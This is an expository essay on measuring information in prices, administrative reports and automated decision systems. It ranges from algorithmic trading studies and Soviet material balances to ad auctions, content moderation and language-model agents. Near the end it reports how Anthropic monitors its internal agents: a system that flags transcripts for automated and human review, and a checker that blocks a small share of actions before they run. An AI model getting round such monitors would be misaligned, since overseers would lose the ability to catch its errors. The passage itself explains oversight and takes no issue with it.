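A more useful test is to ask what would happen to the price if a particular trader were absent. Without the winner of a race, the price would usually reach the same level a few microseconds later. Without the analyst, her information might not have reached the price until the manufacturer's next earnings report, weeks or months later. An information share measures how closely a group's orders are linked to lasting price changes, not how long the information would otherwise have taken to arrive.

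### Does automated trading discourage research?

Programs could make research less profitable by detecting informed investors' trades. If the analyst's program buys gradually, other programs may detect the pattern and raise their prices before it finishes buying. She then earns less from her month of work and has less reason to study the next company.

Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, measured how much of the information in a scheduled disclosure had already reached the share price, using 54,879 observations that each cover one American stock for one quarter. For example, if a share rises by $10 between the month before an earnings report and the days after it, and $4 of the rise comes before the report, the price anticipated 40 per cent of the change.

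Weller found that each one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading was associated with 9 to 13 per cent less information in prices before disclosures. In the example, that would lower the anticipated share from 40 per cent to about 35 or 36. Prices can therefore react faster to news while containing less information before it comes out.

An experiment by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supports the same conclusion. The SEC increased the smallest allowed price step for a randomly chosen group of stocks. Algorithmic trading in these stocks fell, and their prices became better predictors of the next quarter's earnings. The random selection makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. But a larger price step also changes the cost of trading, so the fall in algorithmic trading may not explain all of the improvement.

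### Have prices become better at predicting earnings?

Over longer periods, prices seem to have become more informative about some companies. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have financial markets become more informative?*, studied large American companies in the S&P 500 from 1960 to 2014. They tested how well differences in the companies' stock market valuations predicted differences in their later earnings, after allowing for current earnings and industry.

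Their measure rose by about 60 per cent for earnings three years ahead and 80 per cent for those five years ahead, but only modestly for those one year ahead. Suppose that in 1960, a company with a typically high valuation for its industry earned $1 million more than average three years later. A 60 per cent increase would mean that a typically high valuation now predicts an extra $1.6 million.

Predictions from prices may improve because investors discover more, or because companies publish more of what their managers already know. In the second case, the price tells the managers nothing new. Bai and colleagues found several signs that investors' own research had also increased. For example, predictions from prices improved more for companies with a large share of institutional investors and for fast-growing companies, whose prospects are hard for insiders to judge alone. They acknowledge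 that none of these tests is perfect.

The result also depends on the measure and the companies studied. In a working paper with the same title, Bai, Philippon and Savov (2013) used stock and bond prices to forecast earnings and found that the forecasts had not improved since 1960. Their later paper shows an apparent decline among companies outside the S&P 500, although the mix of those companies changed a great deal.

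Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022), in *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, argue that price informativeness also depends on how fast a company grows and how volatile its earnings are. They used a model to remove these effects and estimate how much data investors have about each kind of company. Data about large, fast-growing companies became much more abundant, while data about most others stagnated.

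Research on big companies may pay better because investors can put more money behind what they learn. If research costs $1 million and improves an investor's return by 1 percentage point, it earns $10 million on a $1 billion holding but only $500,000 on a $50 million holding, so it is worth doing only for the larger one. Cheaper computing can therefore leave prices uninformative about thousands of smaller companies.

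These long-run results neither confirm nor refute Weller's. The improvement in the S&P 500 was steady over 50 years, so it began decades before automated trading became dominant, and automated trading can't be the main cause. Weller studied the weeks before a disclosure, while the improvement concerns earnings several years away. Fast trading could discourage some short-term research even as investors get better at judging companies' long-term prospects.

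### What trader labels miss

Nasdaq's list of 26 firms leaves out large banks such as Goldman Sachs, which also run fast trading programs, and firms that send their orders through those banks. The true share of high-frequency trading in large stocks in 2008 and 2009 was therefore probably higher than 42 per cent. On EBS, "manual" means that someone entered the order on a special keyboard. An order would therefore count as manual even if the trader typed in whatever a program recommended, and as automated even if the program was carrying out a person's detailed instructions.

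The EBS records end in 2017, before today's language models existed. A language-model agent that reads company filings and estimates next year's sales would be doing a kind of research. Under existing labels, it would fall into the same category as a program that only races to react to a price in Chicago, so a rise in the automated share wouldn't show which kind of program was responsible.

People's aims also influence automated trades through the design of the programs. Suppose a fund's members vote to avoid tobacco companies, and its managers add that rule to the program that buys shares. The members' decision carries at most 1 bit but affects every later purchase, and if enough funds do the same, the price of tobacco shares may fall. The exchange records only the program's orders, so to trace the effect back to the members, a researcher would need the fund's instructions and an estimate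 of what the program would have bought without them.

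## Counting what administrative reports carry upward

Market prices don't show how many children will need school places next year or which bridges are unsafe, so governments also rely on reports. Households, firms and local offices fill in forms, a regional office condenses the forms into totals, and a ministry picks out a few figures for the person who decides. Far more information enters at the bottom than reaches the top, so anyone estimating how much reports carry has to specify the level at which they measure it.

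### Forms at the bottom

The United States keeps unusually detailed figures on how long its forms take to complete. Agencies must estimate the time the public spends each year on everything they ask it to report. They multiply the number of respondents by how often each one responds in a year and by the average time per response. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, notes in a review of their methods that they must also consult the public about these estimates.

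The White House's Office of Management and Budget adds the estimates together. Its *Tackling the Time Tax* (2024) gives a total of 10.5 billion hours for the 2023 fiscal year, including 6.7 billion from the Treasury, which collects taxes. By the time the American Action Forum, a think tank, checked in 2024 for *Biden's Paperwork Burden Report Shows Need for Structural Reform*, the total had risen to a record 12.1 billion hours.

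*Americans spend $146 billion and 11.6 billion hours doing their taxes* (Gioino, 2026) reports 11.6 billion hours and 210 billion responses to more than 10,000 forms for 2026. The figures come from an analysis of OMB data by Postal, a company that helps businesses manage official mail. Individual income tax returns take up only 2.1 billion of the hours, although the headline attributes all of them to taxes.

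The 2026 total is about 34 hours per American, including time spent on forms at work. The time-use survey found that Americans spend less than two hours a year on civic activities.

An average response takes 3.3 minutes, in which a person could produce about 2,000 bits at 10 bits per second. At that rate, all the responses together could carry at most about 420 trillion bits a year, or 13 million bits per second. The real figure must be far lower, because people spend most of the time reading instructions, finding receipts and keeping records. A tax return takes 12 hours on average, long enough to type 430,000 bits, but thirty amounts at 13 bits each would carry only 390 bits.

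Even those 390 bits may not be new to the government. Postal's cofounder told Gioino that the government already has the information it needs because payroll companies report it. Although the taxpayer spent 12 hours on the return, it carries no information if the tax office can predict every figure on it.

Changes in the number of hours are also a poor guide to changes in the amount of information. The total for 2023 was 159 million hours higher than the year before, but revised estimates and changes in the number of respondents added 171 million. New laws added 49 million and agencies' own decisions 16 million, while expired or discontinued forms removed 77 million.

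OMB's *Government-Wide Totals for Active Information Collections*, an undated count from George W. Bush's presidency, lists 75 billion responses and 9.6 billion hours. By 2026, responses had nearly tripled, while hours had risen by only a fifth. Automatic filing may explain some of the difference, but the totals don't show how people filed.

The channel also adapts slowly because an agency that wants to ask a new question must first go through public consultation and a review. The Niskanen Center's *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* argues that these delays lead agencies to postpone or abandon useful data collection.

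### Samples and indicators

Officials can often learn about everyone by asking a small fraction of them. The US tax agency, for example, surveys taxpayers about how long they spend on their taxes. It collects about 202,000 responses a year, each taking roughly 19 minutes, according to PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), while it expects about 169 million individual returns.

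The information in a survey result depends on what the receiver expected. If both the forecast and the survey have errors that follow a bell curve, the result carries

½ log₂(1 + σ²/ε²) bits

where σ is the typical error of the forecast and ε is the typical error of the survey. Suppose a minister expects unemployment to be 4 per cent, give or take 0.2 points, and the survey is accurate to 0.1 points. The result gives her 1.2 bits. A sample four times as large would halve the survey's error and give her 2 bits. However large the sample already is, quadrupling it adds at most 1 bit.

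If the minister receives 200 indicators a month at 2 bits each, she gets at most 4,800 bits a year. She could get that much from reading ordinary text for about four minutes. The information that doesn't reach her is still useful, because officials use most forms to make decisions lower down. For example, they use a tax return to settle one person's tax bill and a benefit application to settle one claim.

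### Why a summary can't add information

A mathematical result called the *data-processing inequality* limits what a summary can contain. Let X be conditions in a district, Y the district's report, and Z a summary written from that report alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I stands for mutual information. Somebody who has the report learns nothing more about the district from the summary, because the summary came from the report. Somebody who has only the summary therefore can't know more about the district than somebody who has the report.

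A summary can make information easier to use. A regional office can also add facts from its own inspections, but an estimate should count those inspections as a separate source.

Mistakes reduce the information further. Suppose a clinic reports whether it has enough vaccine, yes and no are equally likely, and each level of the health service reverses the answer it receives 5 per cent of the time. After n levels, the chance of a wrong answer is (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/2, since two mistakes cancel out.

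| Levels | Chance that the final answer is wrong | Bits about the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 13.6% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 20.5% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 32.6% | 0.09 |

Repetition helps most when people compare answers early. If three clerks at every level handle the message independently and pass on the majority answer, 0.78 bits remain after five levels. If the clinic instead sends its answer through three separate chains and the ministry takes the majority at the end, only 0.50 bits remain.

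### Does hierarchy lose information or save time?

In *Bureaucracy*, which includes his 1965 book *The Politics of Bureaucracy*, the economist Gordon Tullock treats the loss of information as a normal result of hierarchy. Each official can pass on only part of what he hears, and has a reason to choose the part his superior wants to hear. If every manager hears from five subordinates and passes on only as much as one of them sent, four-fifths of the material is lost at each level, and one part in 3,125 is left after five levels.

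Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this kind of loss to explain why firms don't grow forever. In his model, only a fraction of what managers intend survives each level, and the losses compound. Suppose nine-tenths survives, five people report to each manager, and each production worker would earn the firm $60,000 if nothing were lost but costs it $40,000, including a share of the managers' pay. With four levels, the firm has 125 production workers, each earning it about $43,700, and makes a profit of about $470,000. With a fifth level, it would have 625 workers, but each would earn it only about $39,400, and the firm would lose about $400,000.

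Other economists start from the time it takes to process information. Roy Radner compared an organisation to a network of computers that work in parallel. If 10,000 offices each report a number and a clerk takes a minute to add one number to a total, a single clerk would need a week of non-stop work. A hundred clerks could each add 100 numbers, then combine their subtotals in pairs over seven rounds, and finish in 107 minutes.

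Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, account for the time people need to absorb one another's reports. Specialists absorb familiar kinds of report faster, so dividing the work among them is worthwhile if it saves more time than they spend communicating. The best networks in their model are centralised, and managers delegate only when they have too much to do.

The two groups of models give different results partly because they involve different tasks. Radner's clerks make no mistakes, and a subtotal keeps everything needed to calculate the total, so the minister can still learn how much coal the country has after seven rounds of addition. But the first subtotal may already hide whether any town has run out, which was Hayek's complaint about statistics. Unlike Radner's clerks, Tullock's officials also have reasons to mislead her.

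### Reports that flatter the sender

A government that reports its own economic growth has a reason to exaggerate it. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official figures with satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows and is hard for governments to fake. He tested whether the same increase in light came with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary.

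Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent. Over 20 years, this would make the economy look about 15 per cent larger than it is. The gap remained after he allowed for differences in factors such as economic structure and electrification. The estimate is an average based on an indirect measure, so it can't show that a particular country lied in a particular year.

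The pattern of exaggeration makes dishonesty more likely. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, an earlier version from April 2018, found a larger gap in years of low growth and before elections. Martinez also told the Harris School of Public Policy that the exaggerated figures were mostly for investment and government spending. Trade figures, which other countries can check against their own, were not exaggerated in this way.

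A constant exaggeration loses no information for a reader who knows its size. If every figure is 35 per cent too high, she can divide by 1.35 to recover the true one. She loses information when some governments exaggerate and others don't, or when the same government exaggerates more in bad years, because she can't tell whether a reported 2.7 per cent is really 2.7 or 2.

Factory managers in the Soviet Union had a similar incentive. *Soviet Planning* (Kushnirsky, 1982) draws on nearly 14 years at a research institute under Gosplan, the state planning committee. Before a reform in 1965, planners judged factories mainly by the gross value of their output, which included unfinished goods. Managers who needed to meet the plan understated their unfinished goods in the planning accounts and overstated them afterwards. A factory could also meet its target by piling up unfinished goods that nobody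 could use. The reform therefore made sales the main target.

A target can remove information from reports even when few people lie outright. Suppose a factory is equally likely to make 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 or 1,100 tractors a year, so an honest report carries 2.3 bits. Planners then offer a bonus for reaching 1,000. If the manager rounds every shortfall up to 1,000, the report carries 1.4 bits. If he also hides any surplus so that planners don't raise next year's target, he always reports 1,000 and the report carries no information. Kushnirsky describes the same caution about materials, where planners based allowances on past use, so factories took care not to let the standard become too demanding.

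### Soviet material balances

Gosplan used reports to do much of what prices do in a market. Its main tool was the *material balance*, which FAS, an American research group, compares to an accountant's balance sheet. One side listed a product's expected sources, and the other listed who needed it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Material Balances*, planners first sent preliminary targets to factories. The factories reported what supplies they would need, and planners then tried to make the two sides match.

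The Soviet economy had about 12 million identifiable goods, but an annual plan included balances for fewer than 30,000, or at most one good in 400, according to *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) on the history blog Merchants and Mechanics. Kushnirsky gives much lower figures for Gosplan alone: more than 2,000 balances for the 1981 annual plan and about 400 for the 1981 to 1985 plan. Ministries and other agencies probably prepared the rest of the annual balances.

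If each of Gosplan's 2,000 balances had 20 entries at 10 bits each, they would contain 400,000 bits. One 10-bit number for each of the 12 million goods would take 120 million bits and still leave out who needed each good.

Each balance covered many different products. The Council of Ministers approved a plan for coal as a whole and for particular coalfields, and Gosplan then divided it by grade and quality. Planners usually counted in tonnes or metres, which give little indication of whether a product suits its purpose. Rolled metal was a notorious case. When the right material wasn't available, factories used whatever they could get, which raised costs and lowered quality.

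Planners took the figures for supply and use in a balance from separate sources, so a mismatch could reveal a mistake. But they often replaced factories' requests with lower figures, which they called "satisfied" demand. A factory that expected a cut had a reason to ask for more than it needed.

Changing one balance also affected others. Producing more oil requires pipes, which are made of steel, which takes coal to make, and transporting the coal uses more fuel. Economists tried to calculate these links with *input-output tables*, which show how much of each product goes into making every other. One table covered about 260 products, so it had up to 67,600 entries. A table for 2,000 products would have 4 million entries, and one for 12 million products would have 144 trillion, although most entries would be zero.

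In 1972 and 1973, Gosplan asked all the ministries to supply data for such tables. The project largely failed. Whenever planners changed a target, the ministries had to recalculate their figures, and Gosplan thought the benefits too small to justify the work.

### Cybersyn

Chile tried to reduce the delay instead. Between 1971 and 1973, Salvador Allende's government built Cybersyn, a system for managing the companies it had nationalised. Stafford Beer, author of *Brain of the Firm*, led the design. Factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago. The government aimed to update these figures daily, whereas ordinary statistics took months.

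A standard telex machine sent about 6.7 characters a second. At 5 bits per character, as in Shannon's teletype, its capacity was about 33 bits per second. A factory that sent ten figures a day at 10 bits each would have needed only about three seconds to send them, and collecting reliable figures was harder than transmitting them.

The software compared each figure with its expected range and flagged unusual ones. The factory got some time to fix a problem before the system alerted a higher level. If one figure in 20 is unusual, knowing whether a figure was flagged provides 0.29 bits, so the factory's ten figures provide 2.9 bits instead of 100. Managers don't have to read routine figures, but they won't hear about a problem if somebody has set the range too wide or chosen the wrong things to measure.

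The telex network proved most useful during a strike in October 1972, when about 40,000 truck drivers stopped work. Gustavo Silva, an official at the state development agency, said it helped the government supply Santiago using only about 200 trucks. Officials mainly needed ordinary messages about where trucks and goods were, rather than the statistical software. A military coup ended the project in September 1973, before anyone could test whether the full system would improve the economy.

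### Live data and automatic summaries

Software can now send data directly from payroll systems, meters and other records to the people who need it. This reduces delays and removes copying mistakes made at the levels in between. It adds less information than the volume of data suggests, because each reading is usually predictable from the one before. People can also still deliberately enter false data.

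The US government's IT Dashboard is a public website where agencies' chief information officers rate the risk of large computer projects. *GAO Finds Federal IT Risk Ratings Understated* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office found that the ratings understated the risk for 24 of 53 projects, including all six it reviewed at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Updating the website more often would have published the same misleading ratings sooner. The Office of Management and Budget now plans to retire the website. That would also remove the information the ratings still provide, since a high-risk rating is believable when officials have little reason to exaggerate their own problems.

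Language models can shorten the chain by reading thousands of local reports and writing one summary for the minister. In the vaccine example, a model that misread 15 per cent of the clinics' answers would preserve 0.39 bits of each answer. Five levels of officials preserve only 0.27 bits, even though each official makes fewer mistakes than the model, because errors can enter at five steps instead of one.

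Independent clerks can also catch one another's errors, but several copies of the same model may all misread a phrase in the same way. If three independent clerks each have a 5 per cent error rate and go with the majority, they preserve 0.94 bits at one level. Three copies of a model with the same error rate preserve only 0.71 bits if they always make the same mistakes, the same as one copy.

Using different models avoids some shared mistakes, but their summaries may disagree, as Najera and colleagues found with public comments. Reports between government offices are usually more standardised, so models may disagree less about them.

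Officials can check a summary against the original reports if they keep them. Suppose a model summarises 10,000 reports and, for 3 per cent of them, leaves out a serious problem. An official who reads 100 of the originals, chosen at random, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such omission.

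## Counting the decisions that automated systems make

Much of the information in votes, prices and reports now reaches institutions that leave many of their decisions to software. The *decision throughput* of a system is the number of separate choices it makes per unit of time. Companies and regulators publish some very large numbers that look like decision throughput but measure different things. Many of the choices included in these numbers are also not separate, because one program applied the same rule to them all.

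### Choosing a unit

Suppose someone opens a social media app, and a program scores 500 posts and shows her the ten with the highest scores. This is one decision if we count feeds, ten if we count posts shown, and 500 if we count scores. The capacity varies too. Picking ten posts in order from 500 can carry about 90 bits, while ranking all 500 can carry about 3,770.

Other industries have the same difficulty:

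| Unit | What one unit can be | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Order message | A new offer to trade, a change to it, a cancellation or a trade | One plan to buy shares can count thousands of times |
| Advertising auction | An offer of one advertising space to many bidders | Offers count even if nobody buys the space |
| Ranked feed | A screen of posts chosen from hundreds | Counting scores instead of feeds multiplies the total by hundreds |
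| Content removal | An item that a platform removes or restricts | Items that the platform checks and leaves alone don't count |
| Token | A fragment of text that a language model reads or writes | A long answer counts for more than a short one with the same conclusion |

Zheng and Meister solved a similar problem with typists by counting only the differences that mattered to the task. A comparable rule for machines is to count an output as a decision only if a different output would have changed what happened to somebody. Under this rule, a bank's refusal of a loan counts as one decision, and the thousands of calculations behind it don't count separately.

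### Why a billion outputs may contain few choices

Suppose a bank's program approves everyone whose credit score is above a threshold, which the bank picked from 1,000 possible values. The program decides a million applications and approves about half. To someone who knows nothing about the applicants, the list of decisions could contain up to a million bits. Someone who has the applications can learn at most 10 bits from the list, because only the threshold is unknown to her. Someone who also knows the threshold learns nothing, because she can already work out every decision.

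In symbols, let X be the inputs, S the program's settings and Y its outputs. For a program that always gives the same answer to the same inputs,

H(Y | X, S) = 0 and H(Y | X) ≤ H(S)

The first part means that the inputs and settings together determine the outputs. The second means that the outputs can't give someone who already has the inputs more information than the settings would. Shannon's machine for computing the digits of π is the extreme case because it needs no inputs.

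Some programs add randomness. A language model, for example, often picks its next word at random from several likely ones. This raises the entropy of the output, but the extra bits come from a random number generator and don't reflect anyone's judgement.

The bank's million decisions still matter to a million people, but if the threshold is too high, the program will make the same mistake about everyone whose score falls between the right level and the threshold. The *effective number of independent choices* is the information in all the decisions together divided by the most information that one decision could carry alone. A yes/no decision can carry at most 1 bit. Someone who already has the applications can learn at most 10 bits from the million decisions, so for that person they count as at most 10 independent choices.

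A different calculation helps when programs aren't identical but tend to make the same mistakes. If N programs' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average error varies as much as it would with only

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent programs. With 1,000 lenders and a correlation of 0.05, this is about 20. With a million lenders, it is still about 20, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. This formula measures how well errors cancel out rather than how many bits the decisions contain, so it needn't give the same answer as the first method.

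### Published rates

The main public figures mix averages with peaks and decisions with attempts. Converted to rates per second, they are:

| What the figure counts | Period | Per second | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in US share and options trading | 2024 | 4.9 million | Average over the whole year, including orders that led to no trade |
| Messages about US options | July 2026 | 136 million | Projected peak |
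| Offers of online advertising space in the US and Europe | 2022 | 5.6 million | A campaign group's estimate, including offers that led to no sale |
| Tokens that Google's models processed | May 2026 | 1.2 billion | Self-reported average, including text the models only read |
| Decisions by Anthropic's research and engineering agents | August 2026 | 370 | Self-reported average |

Adding these rates together would give a total made up almost entirely of tokens.

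### Trading

American regulators track orders, quotes and trades in shares and options through a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). CAT LLC, the company that runs it, counted 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024, according to the SEC. The 2024 total averages about 611 billion events a day over 252 trading days.

This is about ten times what the planners expected. WatersTechnology's *Data Security, Reporting Augmentation Still Pivotal Issues for CAT* (2015) gives an early estimate of 58 billion records a day. In *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), the SEC says unexpectedly heavy trading activity is part of the reason the database costs so much more than the SEC forecast in 2016. But the $135 million CAT LLC paid in cloud computing fees in 2024 was only about 88 cents per million events.

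An event isn't necessarily a decision to trade. If a program offers to sell shares, changes its price nine times and then cancels, it creates eleven events without selling anything. The yearly totals also combine people's orders with programs' orders, and the pension fund analyst's single decision in the earlier example would create at least 5,000 events. So a share of events is an even poorer guide to who supplies information than the shares of price discovery that economists estimate.

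The highest rates come from options, which are contracts to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a set price by a set date. The Options Price Reporting Authority (OPRA), which distributes American options prices, publishes projections so that its customers can install enough equipment. For July 2026, OPRA (2025) projected a maximum of 13.6 million messages in a tenth of a second and 311 billion in a day.

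The first figure is equivalent to 136 million messages a second. If all the day's messages arrived during a trading session of six and a half hours, they would average only 13 million a second. Multiplying the peak rate by the length of the session would therefore overstate the day's total tenfold. The peak rate also depends on the interval over which it is measured. OPRA's projection for the busiest hundredth of a second is equivalent to 156 million messages a second, because averaging over a shorter interval can smooth out less of a burst.

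Actual peaks have been lower. Exegy's *Market Data Capacity Report* (2025) reports more than 50 million options messages a second during the market turmoil over tariffs in April 2025. Exegy sells equipment for handling this traffic, so it has a reason to emphasize high figures.

The options feed, OPRA, sends every message in two identical streams in case one fails, so counting both would double the total. A message takes up about 320 binary digits on average, and treating that size as the amount of information it carries could also inflate the estimate.

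Options messages also depend heavily on one another. Suppose ten firms' programs each quote prices for 500 options on the same share. When the share rises by a cent, the programs recalculate their prices and may send 5,000 new messages. Someone who knew the ten firms' formulas could predict every message from the new share price, so together the messages would carry no more information than that price.

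### Advertising, with a full conversion into bits

In *real-time bidding*, software auctions the advertising space on a web page while the page loads. It sends details about the page and the person opening it to many companies, whose programs decide whether to bid and how much.

In *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimated that the real-time bidding industry sends out people's details 294 billion times a day in the United States and 197 billion times a day in Europe, or 178 trillion times a year in total. The group objects to real-time bidding on privacy grounds and has gone to court over it. Counting every broadcast makes sense for that purpose, but the total isn't a count of advertising decisions.

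*What is Real Time Bidding?* (Geoghegan, 2025) describes real-time bidding as an auction that happens 178 trillion times a year. But a website can offer the same ad space through several exchanges at once, and each exchange may send its own broadcast to potential bidders, so there can be more broadcasts than ad spaces on offer.

The estimate is also rough and getting old. ICCL reports 747 broadcasts a day for the average person in the United States. Dividing 294 billion by 747 gives 394 million people, more than the country's population. The group's page *RTB online ad auctions* still cited the 2022 total in a May 2025 update, although the industry may have changed a good deal since 2022.

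To convert this total into bits, start by treating each broadcast as an auction with ten equally likely winners. The winner's identity then carries log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Multiplying by 178 trillion gives 591 trillion bits a year. This is a ceiling, and several corrections reduce it:

1. **Repeated offers.** Suppose each advertising space leads to five broadcasts. There are then only 35.6 trillion auctions.
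2. **Predictable winners.** Suppose an observer who knows the page and the person can name a favourite that wins 90 per cent of the time, while the other nine bidders are equally likely to win the rest. The winner then carries 0.79 bits.
3. **Shared bidding models.** Geoghegan explains that intermediaries help advertisers work out what each viewer is worth and how much to bid. Suppose the ten advertisers use two such companies, and each company's model picks one of its five clients to put forward. If the observer can predict both picks, the only question left is which of the two wins. At odds of 90 to 10, the answer carries 0.47 bits.
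4. **Fixed programs.** Suppose the observer has all the inputs and knows how the programs work, except for their settings. She can then learn only the settings from the results. Google allows 4,698 companies to receive data about people in the United States. If each changed 500 settings a day, at 10 bits each, the changes would carry about 8.6 billion bits a year.

| Corrections made | Bits per year | Bits per second |
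|---|---|---|
| None | 591 trillion | 19 million |
| Repeated offers | 118 trillion | 3.75 million |
| Predictable winners as well | 28 trillion | 890,000 |
| Shared bidding models as well | 17 trillion | 530,000 |
| Settings only | 8.6 billion | 270 |

The first figure is equivalent to 178 trillion independent choices among ten bidders, and the last to 2.6 billion, about 69,000 times fewer.

All these inputs are assumptions except the number of broadcasts and the number of companies. If the favourite won 50 per cent of the time instead of 90, the winner's identity would carry 2.6 bits instead of 0.79 before the correction for shared models. There could also be two broadcasts for each auction, or twenty. Such changes could move the middle rows by a factor of about ten, but they wouldn't close the gap between them and the last row.

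The gap is so large because the last row measures something different. Most of the variation in who wins comes from differences between the people and pages on offer, and the programs only respond to those differences. The number of auctions, about 1.1 million a second after the first correction, is the right figure for how often software decides which advertisement somebody sees. The settings are a better guide to how many separate choices the advertising companies make.

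Bidding models also learn from past auctions, and retraining one can change millions of its internal numbers. These changes add less to the count of decisions than they seem to, because the training data and method determine the new numbers, apart from any randomness in the training.

### Content moderation and ranking

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give a *statement of reasons* whenever they restrict something a user has posted. Maynard explains in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that this covers removing an item, blocking access to it, showing it to fewer people, limiting it to adults or stopping it from earning money. Platforms also send the statements to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), a study of these statements, notes that platforms upload them automatically.

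A few marketplaces supply most of the billions of statements in the database. According to Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, which charts the data by month, Google Shopping alone files hundreds of millions of statements a month for products it has delisted. A marketplace that bans one type of battery might delist two million offers and file a statement for each, so a single rule would produce two million statements.

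This concentration makes the automated share of all decisions hard to interpret. Suppose a marketplace files 300 million statements, all for automated decisions, and a social network files 10 million, half of them for automated decisions. The combined share is 98 per cent, although the social network's own share is only 50 per cent. A useful figure would cover one platform and one kind of content. It would also separate automated detection from automated decisions, because software can find a suspicious post and leave the decision to a person.

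The platforms supply all these figures themselves. They also publish summary reports, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* explains that the reports and the database now use the same categories, so anyone can check whether their figures match. This check can reveal that a platform has given two different numbers, but not that it has made the same mistake in both places.

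Users can challenge platforms' decisions, and platforms reversed almost 50 million in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Even if the platforms had made only two billion decisions in that time, the reversals would be at most 2.5 per cent of them. A low share of reversals doesn't show that the other decisions were right, because many people never complain.

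The database omits items that a platform checked and left alone. If a program examines a billion posts and removes a million, only the million removals appear, although the program decided a billion times whether to remove a post.

Ordinary ranking is missing too. A platform has to file a statement if it pushes a post down the feed for breaking a rule, but not if its program ranks the post 400th because it predicts that the user will find the post dull. Both can have the same effect on how many people see the post.

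The throughput of ranking depends on how many feeds people load and how many posts the program scores for each. Suppose a billion people each load 20 feeds a day, and the program scores 500 posts per feed. It then ranks about 230,000 feeds a second and computes about 116 million scores a second. If the same model ranks every feed, the differences between feeds come from the data it has about each user, and one change to the model can alter all 20 billion feeds the next day.

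### Language models

Google publishes one of the largest counts of machine output. It says in *I/O 2026* (2026) that its products and services process more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. About 19 billion tokens a minute pass through the connections that other companies' software uses, which would be roughly a quarter of the total if that rate held all month.

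The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, written when the total was lower, argues that such figures mostly measure computing effort rather than real use. One reason is that newer models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* reports that Gemini Flash 2.5 used about 17 times as many tokens as the previous version in one set of tests. Counting each token as a decision would therefore give the newer model about 17 times as many decisions for the same work.

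Tokens are also a poor measure of information. If a model chooses from a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, each token has a capacity of about 18 bits, so Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second would have a capacity of about 21 billion bits a second. If a token is four characters long and English carries 1 bit per character, the figure falls to about 5 billion. If nine of every ten tokens are input, the output carries about 0.5 billion. Someone with the same model and prompts could predict most of that output, because only the random choices between likely words would be new to them.

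Counting the actions of *agents* is closer to counting decisions. Agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running other software. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as more than 30,000.

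Anthropic also said it had analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If 30,000 agents made all of them, each made one about every 80 seconds.

It isn't clear how much work one of these decisions covers. Mint reports that a monitoring system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases a week go to a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) puts the flagged share at one or two in every thousand. Together, these figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, with only two to five decisions in each. Either the transcripts are short or one decision can include many small steps.

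A second system checks every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Its verdicts are decisions too, so a careless count could add them to the agents' choices and reach two billion. The verdicts carry very little information because nearly all of them are approvals. At this rate, each carries 0.00036 bits on average, and a billion carry about 360,000 bits.

The 30,000 agents aren't independent decision-makers either. They do different tasks, but if they run on the same few models, they may tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors had an average correlation of just 0.01, those errors would cancel out no better than the errors of about 100 independent agents.

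Many of the agents' choices also follow from something a person has decided. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. For example, a programmer who asks for a new payment page has made one choice, and the agent might then make several hundred about file names, layouts and tests.

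Another possible unit, from software developers' records, is the *commit*, a set of changes saved together. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, GitHub, a site where developers store code, was receiving 275 million commits a week by mid-2026, and Claude Code was responsible for 2.6 million of the public ones. Dividing the second number by the first would understate Claude Code's share, because the total also includes private commits. A commit can be anything from a corrected comma to a new program, so it isn't a consistent measure of decisions either.

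Outsiders have few ways to check the companies' figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges that standard methods are lacking and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

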